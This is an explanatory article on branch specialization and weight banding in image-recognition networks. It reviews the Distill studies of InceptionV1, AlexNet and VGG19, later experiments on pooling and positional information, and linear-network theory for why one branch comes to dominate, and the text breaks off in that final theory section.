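# Branch specialization and weight banding: large-scale structure in neural networks and its use for interpretability

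## Background: features, circuits and the search for larger structure

Branch specialization and weight banding are two patterns in how image-recognition neural networks are organized. In branch specialization, neurons with related functions gather in one of several parallel pathways. In weight banding, the weights of a network's last convolutional layer form horizontal stripes. Chelsea Voss, Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata, Michael Petrov, Ludwig Schubert and Chris Olah described the first pattern in *Branch Specialization*, published in the online journal Distill on 5 April 2021. The same six people, with Petrov as lead author, published *Weight Banding* three days later. Both articles belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights what computation it carries out. The six were looking for structure larger than the single neurons with which the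 field had begun.

### How a convolutional network works

A network of this kind takes in a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, and puts out a score for every category it can recognize. In between lie layers. The basic part of a *convolutional* layer is the *filter*, a small block of numbers (the weights) that might be three positions wide and three high. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the sum by zero if it is negative. That last step goes by the name ReLU, and the number that comes out is an *activation*. Then the filter moves to the next patch, with the same weights, until it has covered the grid. In symbols:

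$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{i,j,c} W_k(i,j,c)\,a'_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

Here $a'_c(x,y)$ is the value of input $c$ at position $(x,y)$, $W_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$, and $b_k$ is its constant.

Each filter produces its own grid of activations, called a *channel*, and every filter in the next layer can normally use all of these channels as input. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so the network doesn't need separate edge detectors for different parts of the image. Interpretability researchers therefore usually count a whole channel as one neuron. At several points the network also merges neighbouring positions, a step called *pooling*, which shrinks the grid so that each remaining position covers more of the original image. The final layers turn the remaining activations into category scores.

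The weights start out random. During training, the network processes labelled photographs, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The usual training set in this work is ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs. Its labels give only the category, so nobody specifies what the middle layers should respond to. They still come to respond to recognizable things. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

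### InceptionV1 and the question of what a neuron detects

The six authors did most of their work on one network, InceptionV1, which had won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet competition, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* notes. InceptionV1 was attractive because it has only around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one by one, in Distill's view when it introduced the "Circuits thread" in 2020. Its layers have names such as conv2d0, mixed3a and mixed3b, so "3b:379" means neuron 379 of mixed3b. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divided the plan into two difficult steps, understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them.

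The first step relied on *feature visualization*, which *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) had explained at length. One starts with an image of random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the chosen neuron's activation, changes the pixels to raise that activation, and repeats. Without further constraints, this tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the neuron but resembles nothing in a photograph. To prevent this, practitioners penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at every step.

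The other main tool is to run the training images through the network and look at those that activate the neuron most. It helps to use both methods because they fail in different ways. Many of the photographs that most activate 3b:379 show clocks, so someone who saw only the photographs might think it detects clocks, but the synthesized images show curves. Synthesis usually yields a single extreme example, and a neuron could behave quite differently at moderate activations, which are far more common.

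Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested 3b:379 for this. They sampled images across the whole range of its activations, and Cammarata sorted more than 800 by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves in the wrong orientation and images with no curve. Strong activations went with curves, but weak ones often didn't. Weighted by contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. That's plausible, since closer analysis found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had marked as having none, but it means the result depends heavily on the judgement of one person, who was also an author of the claim. Simple computer-drawn arcs give firmer support. Those with the right orientation and curvature raised the neuron's activation up to 24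 standard deviations above its average.

### Features and circuits

A *feature* is a property of the input, such as a curve or a colour contrast, that a network represents by a neuron or by a direction in its activations. A layer with 480 channels has 480 activations at each position in the grid, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 480-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case in which only one neuron has a nonzero weight. This definition of a feature is a working one. Olah conceded in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that "property" tends to mean a property humans can put into words, and a network may well use others.

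A *circuit* is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out a recognizable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the thread, uses the curve detectors of mixed3b as a leading example. The first layer of InceptionV1 consists mostly of filters for edges and colour contrasts. By the third layer, the network has combined edges into short lines and tiny curves. The layer mixed3a contains larger curve detectors, and those in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels.

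Take a curve detector in mixed3a and one in mixed3b with the same orientation. The weights between them form a 5×5 grid, and the positive weights in that grid trace an arc. So the later detector gains activation wherever, along that arc, the earlier one has found a bit of curve running the right way. An early detector for the opposite orientation connects through negative weights along the arc, and lowers the activation. (The 5×5 grid simplifies slightly. InceptionV1 first squeezes its channels through a narrow 1×1 convolution, and the authors multiplied the two steps together, ignoring the ReLU between them.)

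Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this reading in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights of a network by hand according to these principles. Their artificial curve neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations, so the algorithm they described is evidently enough to detect curves. It is harder to tell whether the trained neurons do anything else, because the trained circuit also has many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues could not explain.

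### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several different features. One in mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such *polysemantic* neurons make weights hard to interpret, because a weight between two neurons that each have five meanings represents 25 possible relations at once. Olah and colleagues attributed them to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. In their example, the layer mixed4c has a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

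Three features on two neurons show how this can work. For simplicity, we allow negative activations and give the features directions 120 degrees apart: $(1,0)$, $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. If only the first feature is present, the two neurons hold $(1,0)$. To read the features back, we take the dot product of that pair with each direction, which gives $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. A ReLU then sets the negatives to zero, which recovers the features exactly. If the first two features are present together, the same procedure returns $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $0$, which are the right features at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and both neurons hold zero. The scheme therefore works well only if features are *sparse*, meaning that few are present at the same time. For example, most photographs don't contain both a car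 and a dog.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that learned such triangles, along with pentagons and other regular figures, though they were unsure how much would carry over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a network with no more features than neurons can produce one by rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes.

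A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo the packing. It rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as

$$x \approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where the $d_i$ are learned directions, usually several times as many as there are neurons, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the sum of the strengths, so that on any one input nearly all of them are zero. In the two-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would find the three directions.

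Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the network's first five layers and found detectors for curve orientations that no single neuron covers. The method also separated a neuron that responds to two very different curves, mostly into two features that each respond to one. Another feature still responded to both curves, but it shrank as Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, so it was probably an artefact. Gorton presented these as examples from early work, without a systematic count. The method also has known faults. An autoencoder can split one feature into several, and Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score alone is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the features found.

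In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) re-examined InceptionV1's curve features using a method whose basic unit is a small group of directions instead of a single direction. One group stayed active for curves of every orientation and recovered the whole family as a connected loop. They interpret the separate curve neurons, and Gorton's extra features, as slices of that loop. If they are right, the number of curve features in a layer depends partly on how finely a method divides the loop.

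### From small circuits to larger structure

Even if someone separated every feature cleanly, there would still be a great many of them. The thread was meant to include three articles on the curve family alone, which has ten members in mixed3b, in a network of 10,000 neurons. The number of weights grows faster than the number of neurons, because doubling the channels in two neighbouring layers quadruples the connections between them. A plain 5×5 convolution from 256 channels to 480 has 25 × 256 × 480 weights, about three million, and the largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters by 2022. An account that describes each neuron and weight individually therefore grows with the network.

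Petrov and colleagues called this small scale one of the major limitations of circuits research. Voss and colleagues compared the work so far to studying the anatomy of tiny veins, and asked whether neural networks have anything like a heart or a respiratory system. Two years later, Olah argued in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that there may be too many features to understand unless the features are themselves organized.

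The search was for *structural phenomena*, which are patterns at the scale of a layer or a whole network. A *motif* is a smaller pattern, an arrangement of a few features and weights that recurs within a network. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways that inhibit each other, then joins them in neurons that respond to either. The same arrangement of separate detection followed by merging has also been found elsewhere. *Universality* refers to recurrence across networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1, but they described their evidence for universality in general as anecdotal. A layer-wide pattern that turns up in many networks is both structural and universal.

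The thread reported three structural phenomena: equivariance, branch specialization and weight banding. A network shows equivariance when it contains many transformed copies of one feature (rotated, rescaled or recoloured), connected by weights that are transformed to match. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, count it as both a motif and a structural phenomenon, because a particular kind of equivariance is often widespread in some layers and rare in others.

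The articles on the other two are short, and Distill asked readers to treat everything in the thread as early, exploratory research. Distill was also experimenting with the format, which combined brief articles with comments from specialists in neighbouring fields and an open chat channel, and said it might be great or terrible. *Branch Specialization* includes a comment by Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, two neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, who found it striking that specialization emerged without any rules specific to each branch. The technical notes to *Weight Banding* include a heading for follow-up experiments that had been discussed but not yet run.

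## Weight banding: what it is and what causes it

Ludwig Schubert discovered weight banding by accident and at first took it for a bug. A banded layer stands out because its filters share the same horizontal stripes, which look unlike anything in the earlier layers. No single weight in the layer is unusual.

### How to see the stripes

In a network's first layer, each position in a filter has three weights, one each for red, green and blue, so you can display the filter as a small colour image. In a late layer, each position has hundreds of weights, one for every input channel. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) recommends reducing these to three with *non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF).

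Take a neuron with a 5×5 filter. Its weights to the previous layer form a table with 25 rows, one per position, and a column for each input channel. NMF approximates this table by the product of two much smaller ones:

$$W(i,j,c)\approx\sum_{r=1}^{3}S_r(i,j)\,F_r(c)$$

Each $F_r$ is a fixed mixture of input channels, and $S_r(i,j)$ is the amount of that mixture at position $(i,j)$. Ordinary NMF allows no negative numbers in either of the small tables, but network weights are often negative, so Petrov and colleagues used a "one-sided" version that restricts only one table. The three amounts at each position become the red, green and blue values of one pixel. The order of the mixtures is arbitrary, so they used a rule of thumb to match the colours from neuron to neuron. The picture shows how a filter's weights are laid out in space, but very little about what the neuron detects.

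A horizontal stripe means that the weights stay about the same from left to right and change from top to bottom. If $i$ is the horizontal position in the filter and $j$ the vertical one, then $W(i,j,c)\approx G(j,c)$, and the filter's output before the ReLU is

$$b+\sum_{j,c}G(j,c)\sum_i a'_c(x+i,\,y+j)$$

The inner sum adds up one row of the patch, so the filter distinguishes above from below but not left from right. It compares the relative positions of rows within its own patch, and responds the same way wherever that arrangement occurs in the image. Real stripes match the formula only approximately, and some filters have slightly more weight in the middle of the central band.

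### Why a network might learn them

After their last convolution, many networks apply *global average pooling*, which replaces each channel's whole grid by its average. For a 7×7 grid,

$$\bar a_k=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y}a_k(x,y)$$

The average reflects how strongly a feature is present but not where it was in the grid. *Weight Banding* proposes that the stripes are a learned way to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise discard.

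Suppose a layer has one channel for sky and one for grass, on a grid of four rows and four columns. In an upright photograph, the sky channel is 1 in the top two rows and 0 below, and the grass channel is the reverse. Both channels average ½. If you turn the photograph upside down, both still average ½, so you can't use the averages to tell the two images apart.

Now suppose we add a 3×3 filter. Its weights are ⅓ on sky at each position in the top row, ⅓ on grass at each position in the bottom row, and zero elsewhere, and it adds a constant of −1. In the normal photograph, wherever the filter fits inside the grid, its top row lies on sky and its bottom row on grass, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In the inverted photograph, the sum is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. The new channel averages 1 for the normal photograph and 0 for the inverted one, so averaging no longer removes the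 information about vertical order. This filter is banded because its weights don't change along a row.

Some filters in trained networks depend on vertical order. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues show a car neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to windows above wheels. But that filter isn't striped, so vertical order alone doesn't explain why a whole layer would have bands.

### The experiments

To find out which design choices matter, Petrov and colleagues built a simplified network that they could alter one part at a time. It has six groups of convolutions, separated by pooling that combines the squares of neighbouring activations. Global average pooling then reduces the output to 512 values, and a *fully connected* layer, in which every output has its own weight for every input, turns these into 1,001 scores. When trained for 90 passes through ImageNet, the network reliably developed bands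 in its last convolutional layer, 5b, and usually in the two layers before it.

In the first experiment, researchers rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, and the bands came out vertical. A coding error or numerical quirk tied to one axis of the network would have left them horizontal, so the bands must come from the images. Gravity is the obvious reason, because it puts sky above ground and roofs above doors, whereas most scenes look equally natural in a mirror. But the training method may also contribute. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, which introduced the VGG networks, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) randomly flipped training images left to right, which removes any information in left-right order. If a training procedure flips the images before rotating them, the direction without information rotates too, so the experiment wouldn't separate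 the two explanations.

Next they removed the global averaging, which gave the fully connected layer access to all 49 positions in the final 7×7 grid, and the bands disappeared. This is the main evidence for the hypothesis. It is stronger than a comparison of existing networks because they changed the architecture and trained a network from scratch. But the change also made the fully connected layer 49 times larger, from about half a million weights to 25 million, and the network overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of its training images. Either the larger layer or the overfitting could in principle affect what the convolutional layers learn.

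A third version averaged only along rows. This left seven values per channel, one for each height in the image, so the fully connected layer grew only sevenfold. If bands exist to carry vertical information past the pooling, they were unnecessary in this network. Layer 5b lost its bands, but the layer before it, 5a, had clear bands like those in the original 5b. Petrov and colleagues found this surprising and described the bands as reappearing in 5a. But the unmodified network usually had some banding there already, so it's hard to know how much of the banding in 5a was new. Either way, the hypothesis as stated doesn't explain why 5a had bands when no later step discarded vertical position. Perhaps comparing what is above with what is below is useful in late layers for other reasons.

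The team judged the bands mostly from pictures, but also clustered a normalized form of the weights to compare how common each type of band was across experiments.

### Larger networks, and a problem with the comparison

Petrov and colleagues then trained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 from scratch with the same two changes. Rotation affected the bands in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated them in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but VGG19 kept bands that looked much like the originals, which the article does not explain.

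The original design of VGG19 suggests an explanation. Simonyan and Zisserman gave their networks five *max-pooling* steps, each of which keeps the largest value in every 2×2 block. The fifth comes straight after the last convolution and leaves a 7×7 grid, and the first fully connected layer has separate weights for each of those 49 positions. Training involves no global averaging. (At test time they did average the category scores over positions in larger images, but by then the weights were fixed.)

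AlexNet and VGG19 both have max pooling after their last convolution, followed by fully connected layers that can treat each position differently, yet only VGG19 has bands. *Weight Banding* offers AlexNet as its natural counterexample, but wrongly describes it as having no pooling operation after the last convolution, and groups VGG19 with the networks that have one.

| Network | Pooling after the last convolution, as designed | Bands in the last layer | With images rotated | With pooling removed |
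|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified network | global average | horizontal | vertical | none |
| InceptionV1 | global average | horizontal | vertical | none |
| ResNet50 | global average | horizontal | vertical | none |
| VGG19 | max, 2×2 blocks | horizontal | vertical | horizontal |
| AlexNet | max | none | untested | untested |

The contrast with AlexNet is poor evidence about pooling because AlexNet differs from the other networks in many ways. For example, it has five convolutional layers where VGG19 has 16, and it splits some of them into two branches. But the weights of AlexNet's first fully connected layer vary strongly with height in the image. This somewhat supports the hypothesis, since we would expect it if vertical position is useful and a network without global averaging can use it directly in that layer.

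The VGG19 exception fits the hypothesis poorly whichever version of the network Petrov and colleagues trained. If they trained the original design, they removed only a 2×2 max pool, and the fully connected layers had access to vertical position both before and after. The hypothesis then correctly predicts no change, but it doesn't explain why VGG19 had bands in the first place. If they instead added global averaging to VGG19, removing it should have eliminated the bands, but the bands remained.

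In three networks, the bands in the last layer vanish without global average pooling, so pooling contributes to banding there. But it isn't necessary for banding in the original VGG19 design.

### Other ways for position to survive

The hypothesis also assumes that spatial information can survive global averaging, and later work supports this. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, pasted small photographs into one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to name the cell. The network's final step was global average pooling, with one channel per cell. It was right every time on grids of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7. In a version that randomly shuffled the averaged channels before passing them to a last layer, accuracy on the 7×7 grid fell to 21%, against about 2% for guessing. So position is encoded in which channels are active. If one channel responds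 mostly to objects on the left, a high average for that channel indicates an object on the left.

Training a network to report position shows only that position can pass through the pooling step. The supplementary experiment is more relevant to banding because it tests an ordinary classifier. Islam and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, froze its weights, and trained only a small readout that computes weighted sums of channels and averages them over the grid. The readout recovered the location. Averaging the channels before weighting them would give the same numbers, so the pooled averages must contain the location, which means the classifier passes position through its pooling step.

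Weight banding is probably not how a network encodes position, or at least not the only way. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, trained a single convolutional layer to produce a map of horizontal or vertical position from the activations of frozen ImageNet classifiers. For ResNet-152, the correlation between the predicted and true maps was 0.93 for horizontal position and 0.95 for vertical. For VGG16, it was 0.74 and 0.82. The layer recovered vertical position slightly better, but it recovered horizontal position, which banded filters don't capture, nearly as well.

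They traced much of this to *zero padding*, the border of zeros that networks add around each grid so that a filter can be centred on the edge positions. A filter that overlaps the border receives different input from one in the middle, and later layers can spread that difference inwards. When they removed the padding from VGG16, the horizontal correlation dropped from 0.74 to 0.38. Part of that drop may have occurred because removing the padding damaged a network trained with it. *Position, Padding and Predictions*, a larger follow-up by Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), also identifies zero padding as the cause, and reports that position information can help or hurt depending on the task.

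These results concern *absolute* position, meaning where something is in the image. Bands encode relative position, which *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* explicitly excludes. The results make it plausible that a network would spread spatial information across its channels before pooling, but they don't test whether the bands do this.

### Does the information matter?

The rotation experiment shows that bands depend on the data. Petrov and colleagues took it as a sign that bands encode useful information, which is a stronger claim, because a network can learn a regularity that barely affects its accuracy. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, measured how much late layers need spatial order. They randomly rearranged the positions within every channel before each of the last few convolutions, so no filter could rely on one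 thing being above another.

When Fan and colleagues applied the shuffling only at test time, to the last four of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, fell from 74.1% to 23.5%. When they also shuffled during training, the network still reached 74.1%. On ImageNet, shuffling the input to VGG16's last convolution changed accuracy from 73.0% to 73.5%, and doing the same in the last block of ResNet50 lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Networks trained in the usual way thus rely on spatial order in their late layers, but they lose little accuracy when trained without it. Earlier layers may compensate, much as 5a had bands when 5b didn't. The bands could be useful to a network that has them without being necessary.

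No later study appears to have tested weight banding directly. The closest is *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), which surveyed more than half a billion 3×3 filter kernels from 391 trained networks. Kernels in the last tenth of a network's depth differed most from the rest, which fits with something unusual happening there, but differences by depth were small compared with those between tasks. The paper cites the banding article but doesn't look for stripes. Someone could use its public collection of filters to count how many networks have stripes, with and without global averaging.

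Petrov and colleagues were unsure whether banding is good or bad. They suggested that if spatial information could reach the output by a more efficient route, the channels might be free to represent relationships between features without also tracking position. They saw banding as a consistent link between a design decision and the resulting weights. Findings of this kind might one day inform how people build networks, but they made no recommendation based on this one.

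## Branch specialization: the evidence and the proposed causes

Like weight banding, branch specialization connects a design decision to what a network learns. The designer divides some layers into *branches*, which are sequences of layers that run in parallel and exchange no activations until a later layer joins their outputs. *Branch Specialization* reports that features of one type often gather in one branch, whereas in an ordinary layer a given feature could form at any neuron, because nothing distinguishes the neurons before training.

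### Three kinds of branch

AlexNet has branches because it was too large for the memory of one graphics processor (GPU). Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, split each convolutional layer evenly across two GPUs. To save time, the GPUs exchanged activations only at certain points. Filters in the second layer take input only from the first-layer channels on their own GPU. Filters in the third layer take input from both GPUs, and those in the fourth and fifth only from their own. AlexNet therefore has one pair of branches in layers one and two, and another in layers three to five. The two branches in each pair have the same design.

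In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) built InceptionV1 from nine blocks, each with four branches that have different filter sizes, so that the network could process an image at several scales at once. Large filters take a lot of computation, so the network reduces the number of channels before applying them. Most of the evidence below comes from two of these blocks, mixed3a and mixed3b.

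| Branch | Neurons in mixed3a | Neurons in mixed3b |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 filters | 64 | 128 |
| 3×3 filters | 128, reading 96 squeezed channels | 192, reading 128 |
| 5×5 filters | 32, reading 16 squeezed channels | 96, reading 32 |
| Pooling, then 1×1 filters | 32 | 64 |
| Whole layer | 256 | 480 |

Residual networks such as ResNet50 count as branched only on one reading. Each of their blocks computes something from its input and adds the result to that input, so two blocks in a row give

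$$x_2 = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2\big(x_0+f_1(x_0)\big)$$

The second block's input includes what the first one added, so by the strict definition they are not branches. But if that addition has little effect on $f_2$, its output is close to $f_2(x_0)$, and the two blocks work almost in parallel. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) supports this reading. It describes a residual network as a collection of many paths and reports that deleting layers does only modest damage. Voss and colleagues say that in very deep residual networks such as ResNet-152, blocks typically specialize, perhaps because a block's exact position matters less there, but they give no counts.

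### Colour and edges in AlexNet

The first layer of AlexNet has 96 filters, 48 on each GPU. Krizhevsky and colleagues noticed that the filters on one GPU largely ignored colour, while those on the other mostly responded to it. The first group consists largely of *Gabor filters*, which detect edges or stripes of a particular orientation and spacing. The same division appeared in every run, regardless of the random starting weights, though the colour filters could end up on either GPU.

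Voss and colleagues found that the division extends to the second layer. It also recurred when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the first few layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes. They then split the first layer of a small network four ways, which produced one branch for fine black-and-white patterns, one for coarser, mostly black-and-white patterns, and two for colour at different scales. They don't report how many networks they trained or how clean each split was, but their findings agree with those of Krizhevsky's team, which makes the basic result hard to doubt.

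Specialization is much less clear in AlexNet's later layers. Voss and colleagues describe dozens of small clusters of neurons, each in one branch or the other, but admit that they might be seeing patterns in noise. They suggest that specialization is easiest to see when a branch makes up only a small part of its layer, because a small branch can hold just a few kinds of feature, while one with half the neurons has to hold many.

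### Counting neurons in InceptionV1

In InceptionV1, some groups of related neurons are entirely within a layer's small 5×5 branch. All nine neurons in mixed3a that distinguish colour from black and white are in its 5×5 branch. In mixed3b, the 5×5 branch contains all 30 neurons that Voss and colleagues classed as related to curves, including detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes.

We can work out how likely the first result would be by chance. If the nine detectors were scattered at random over the 256 neurons of mixed3a, the first would land in the 5×5 branch with probability 32/256. That leaves 31 places in the branch among 255 neurons, and so on:

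$$\frac{32}{256}\times\frac{31}{255}\times\cdots\times\frac{24}{248}\approx 2.5\times10^{-9}$$

This is about 2.5 in a billion. The same calculation for the 30 curve-related neurons gives about 2 in $10^{23}$.

These figures assume that the feature families were chosen without regard to the branches. Voss and colleagues calculated the figures only after noticing the pattern, so there were more opportunities to find one by chance. This hardly matters here, since even a thousand opportunities would raise the first figure to only about 2.5 in a million.

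A bigger worry is that knowing a neuron's branch may have influenced how it was labelled. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the neurons by hand into families they called "ad-hoc". They relied partly on each neuron's weights from the previous layer, and the size of the weight grid shows which branch the neuron is in. Someone who sees an arc in a 5×5 grid may be readier to write "curve" than someone looking at a single weight. But the bias would have to be large to explain the result. Even if the team had overlooked two black-and-white detectors in other branches, the probability of at least nine of the eleven being in the 5×5 branch by chance would be only about one in nine million. The labels are public, so someone could repeat the count with labellers who don't know the branches.

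So the neurons are clearly not placed at random, but the calculation doesn't explain why. The 5×5 branch has the largest filters in its layer, and perhaps curve detectors form there simply because large filters are good at detecting curves. Voss and colleagues raise this objection themselves, but reply that the 5×5 branch specializes in colour in mixed3a and in curves in mixed3b, even though these neighbouring layers have fairly similar features. Mixed3a does have curve detectors, so they must be in branches with smaller filters.

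This rules out a simple rule that large filters attract curves, but filter size could still be a cause, because different features might benefit most from a large filter in different layers. The first layer of AlexNet is better evidence on this point, since its two branches have filters of the same size and still specialize. However, AlexNet's pattern is clear only near the input. InceptionV1 has a clear pattern in later layers, but its branches are mismatched. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports more examples from mixed4a to mixed4e, which have the same mismatch.

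### The proposed feedback loop

Voss and colleagues suspect that a feedback loop during training amplifies small initial differences between branches. Suppose that, by chance, the early part of one branch responds slightly more to colour than the early part of another. Complex colour features are then easier to form in the later part of that branch, so training tends to form them there. Once they exist, getting more colour information from the early part would reduce the error further, so gradient descent makes the early part respond more to colour.

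The squeezed channels in InceptionV1 might make the loop strong. All 32 neurons in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a receive the previous layer's output through the same 16 channels. If those channels carry mostly colour information, they help distinguish colour from grey but are poor for finding curves. Features that need the same inputs can share the 16 channels, while unrelated features would compete for them.

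"Branch Specialization" offers the loop as an intuition and does not follow features through training to look for it. The loop also does not explain why the same division recurs. The paper's separate hypothesis for this is that networks without branches already contain the same grouping.

### Tests with simple images

In *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, Li and Deza (2021) used a problem small enough that they could vary the branches and the training separately. They generated images of Gabor patches (blurred stripes) and trained a two-branch network to predict the angle of the stripes and the average colour. One branch was convolutional, which suits detecting edges, and the other was fully connected, which suits averaging over the whole image. To find out what each branch did, they silenced one and measured the error of the other.

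The tasks separated completely between the branches. The mean squared error on angle was 0.0074 for both the whole network and the convolutional branch alone. For the fully connected branch alone it was 0.3367, the same as with both branches silenced. In all ten runs, the convolutional branch handled angle and the fully connected branch handled colour. Changing the relative importance of the two tasks made no difference. When the network had only one task, it used only one branch.

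Li and Deza then used two identical convolutional branches and had the network estimate both angle and size. The average error on angle was 0.050 with only one branch active, 0.272 with only the other, and 0.338 with both silenced. So the branches specialized even without a difference in design, though less completely. Li and Deza write that the two tasks went to different branches, but the branch they label as more important for size also seems to be the one that did better on angle. A single branch may therefore have done most of both tasks in some runs, which would still concentrate each task in one branch but would not divide the tasks between branches.

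Finally, they trained on one task at a time and switched between the two. Each task still ended up in one branch when they switched after every pass through the data, but both branches contributed to both tasks when they switched every ten passes. In the slow-switching networks, removing the less important branch raised the error on angle from 0.084 to 0.125, and removing the more important one raised it to 0.245. How often training switches tasks therefore affects specialization. However, the slow-switching networks also learned much less well, with an error of 0.084 before any branch was removed, compared with 0.0065 for the fast-switching ones, so some of the sharing may just reflect incomplete learning.

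These experiments show that identical branches can come to do different amounts of work, but they track whole tasks and don't measure how the early and late parts of a branch affect each other. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2021) found that dividing another toy network into parts did not in general make the parts specialize. They specialized only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable. In *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, Brokman and Gilboa (2022) summed the outputs of 16 identical small networks trained to classify photographs, and found that some specialized in particular categories while others produced almost no output.

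### Why a small lead can grow

*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) shows mathematically how this can happen in linear networks, which are simpler because they have no ReLU. Each layer just multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network can compute only linear functions. Training is still complicated because the weights of different layers multiply each other.

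A "feature" in this theory is a pattern in the input paired with a pattern in the desired output, chosen mathematically so that the network can learn each pair independently. The network should reproduce one such feature with strength $S$, using several parallel paths of $L$ layers each. If we assume for simplicity that every layer of path $h$ multiplies the feature by the same amount $a_h$, the whole path has strength $s_h=a_h^L$. The outputs of the paths add up, so the remaining error is $r=S-\sum_h s_h$, and training reduces $\tfrac12 r^2$.

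The effect of changing one layer depends on the product of all the others, which is $a_h^{L-1}$. With very small training steps, each layer therefore changes at the rate $a_h^{L-1}r$, and the whole path changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds_h}{dt}=L\,a_h^{L-1}\cdot a_h^{L-1}r=L\,s_h^{\,2-2/L}\,r$$

The error $r$ is the same for every path, so the growth of two paths differs only through their current strengths:

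$$\frac{ds_1/dt}{ds_2/dt}=\left(\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right)^{2-2/L}$$

For two layers, the exponent is 1 and both paths grow by the same percentage, so a path that starts 20% ahead stays 20% ahead. For more than two layers, the exponent is greater than 1 and the stronger path grows by a larger percentage. Its lead keeps growing until the two paths together have removed the error.

To see how much depth matters, let the paths start at 0.0012 and 0.0010 and let the target be 1. For $L>2$, the equation keeps $s_1^{2/L-1}-s_2^{2/L-1}$ constant during training, so we can calculate the final shares.

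| Layers in each path | Share of the stronger path | Share of the weaker path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 79% | 21% |
| 4 | 93% | 7% |
| 20 | 99% | 1% |

The layer that rejoins the paths counts as the last layer of each path, so the first pair of branches in AlexNet has three layers. The theory therefore predicts a clear but not total imbalance there.

Simulations by Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice agreed with the analysis. Two-layer paths shared features more or less evenly, while in seven-layer paths each of the strongest features was largely in one path. The general trend held when they added ReLUs. Which path ended up with a feature depended on the random starting weights.

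### Large training steps can reverse it

The derivation assumes very small steps, and real training takes larger ones. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, found that this can undo the concentration. (They print the exponent in the ratio above as $L-1$, which is correct for the strengths of single layers, $a_1/a_2$, but not for whole paths. Both exponents exceed 1 when $L>2$, so the lead widens either way.)

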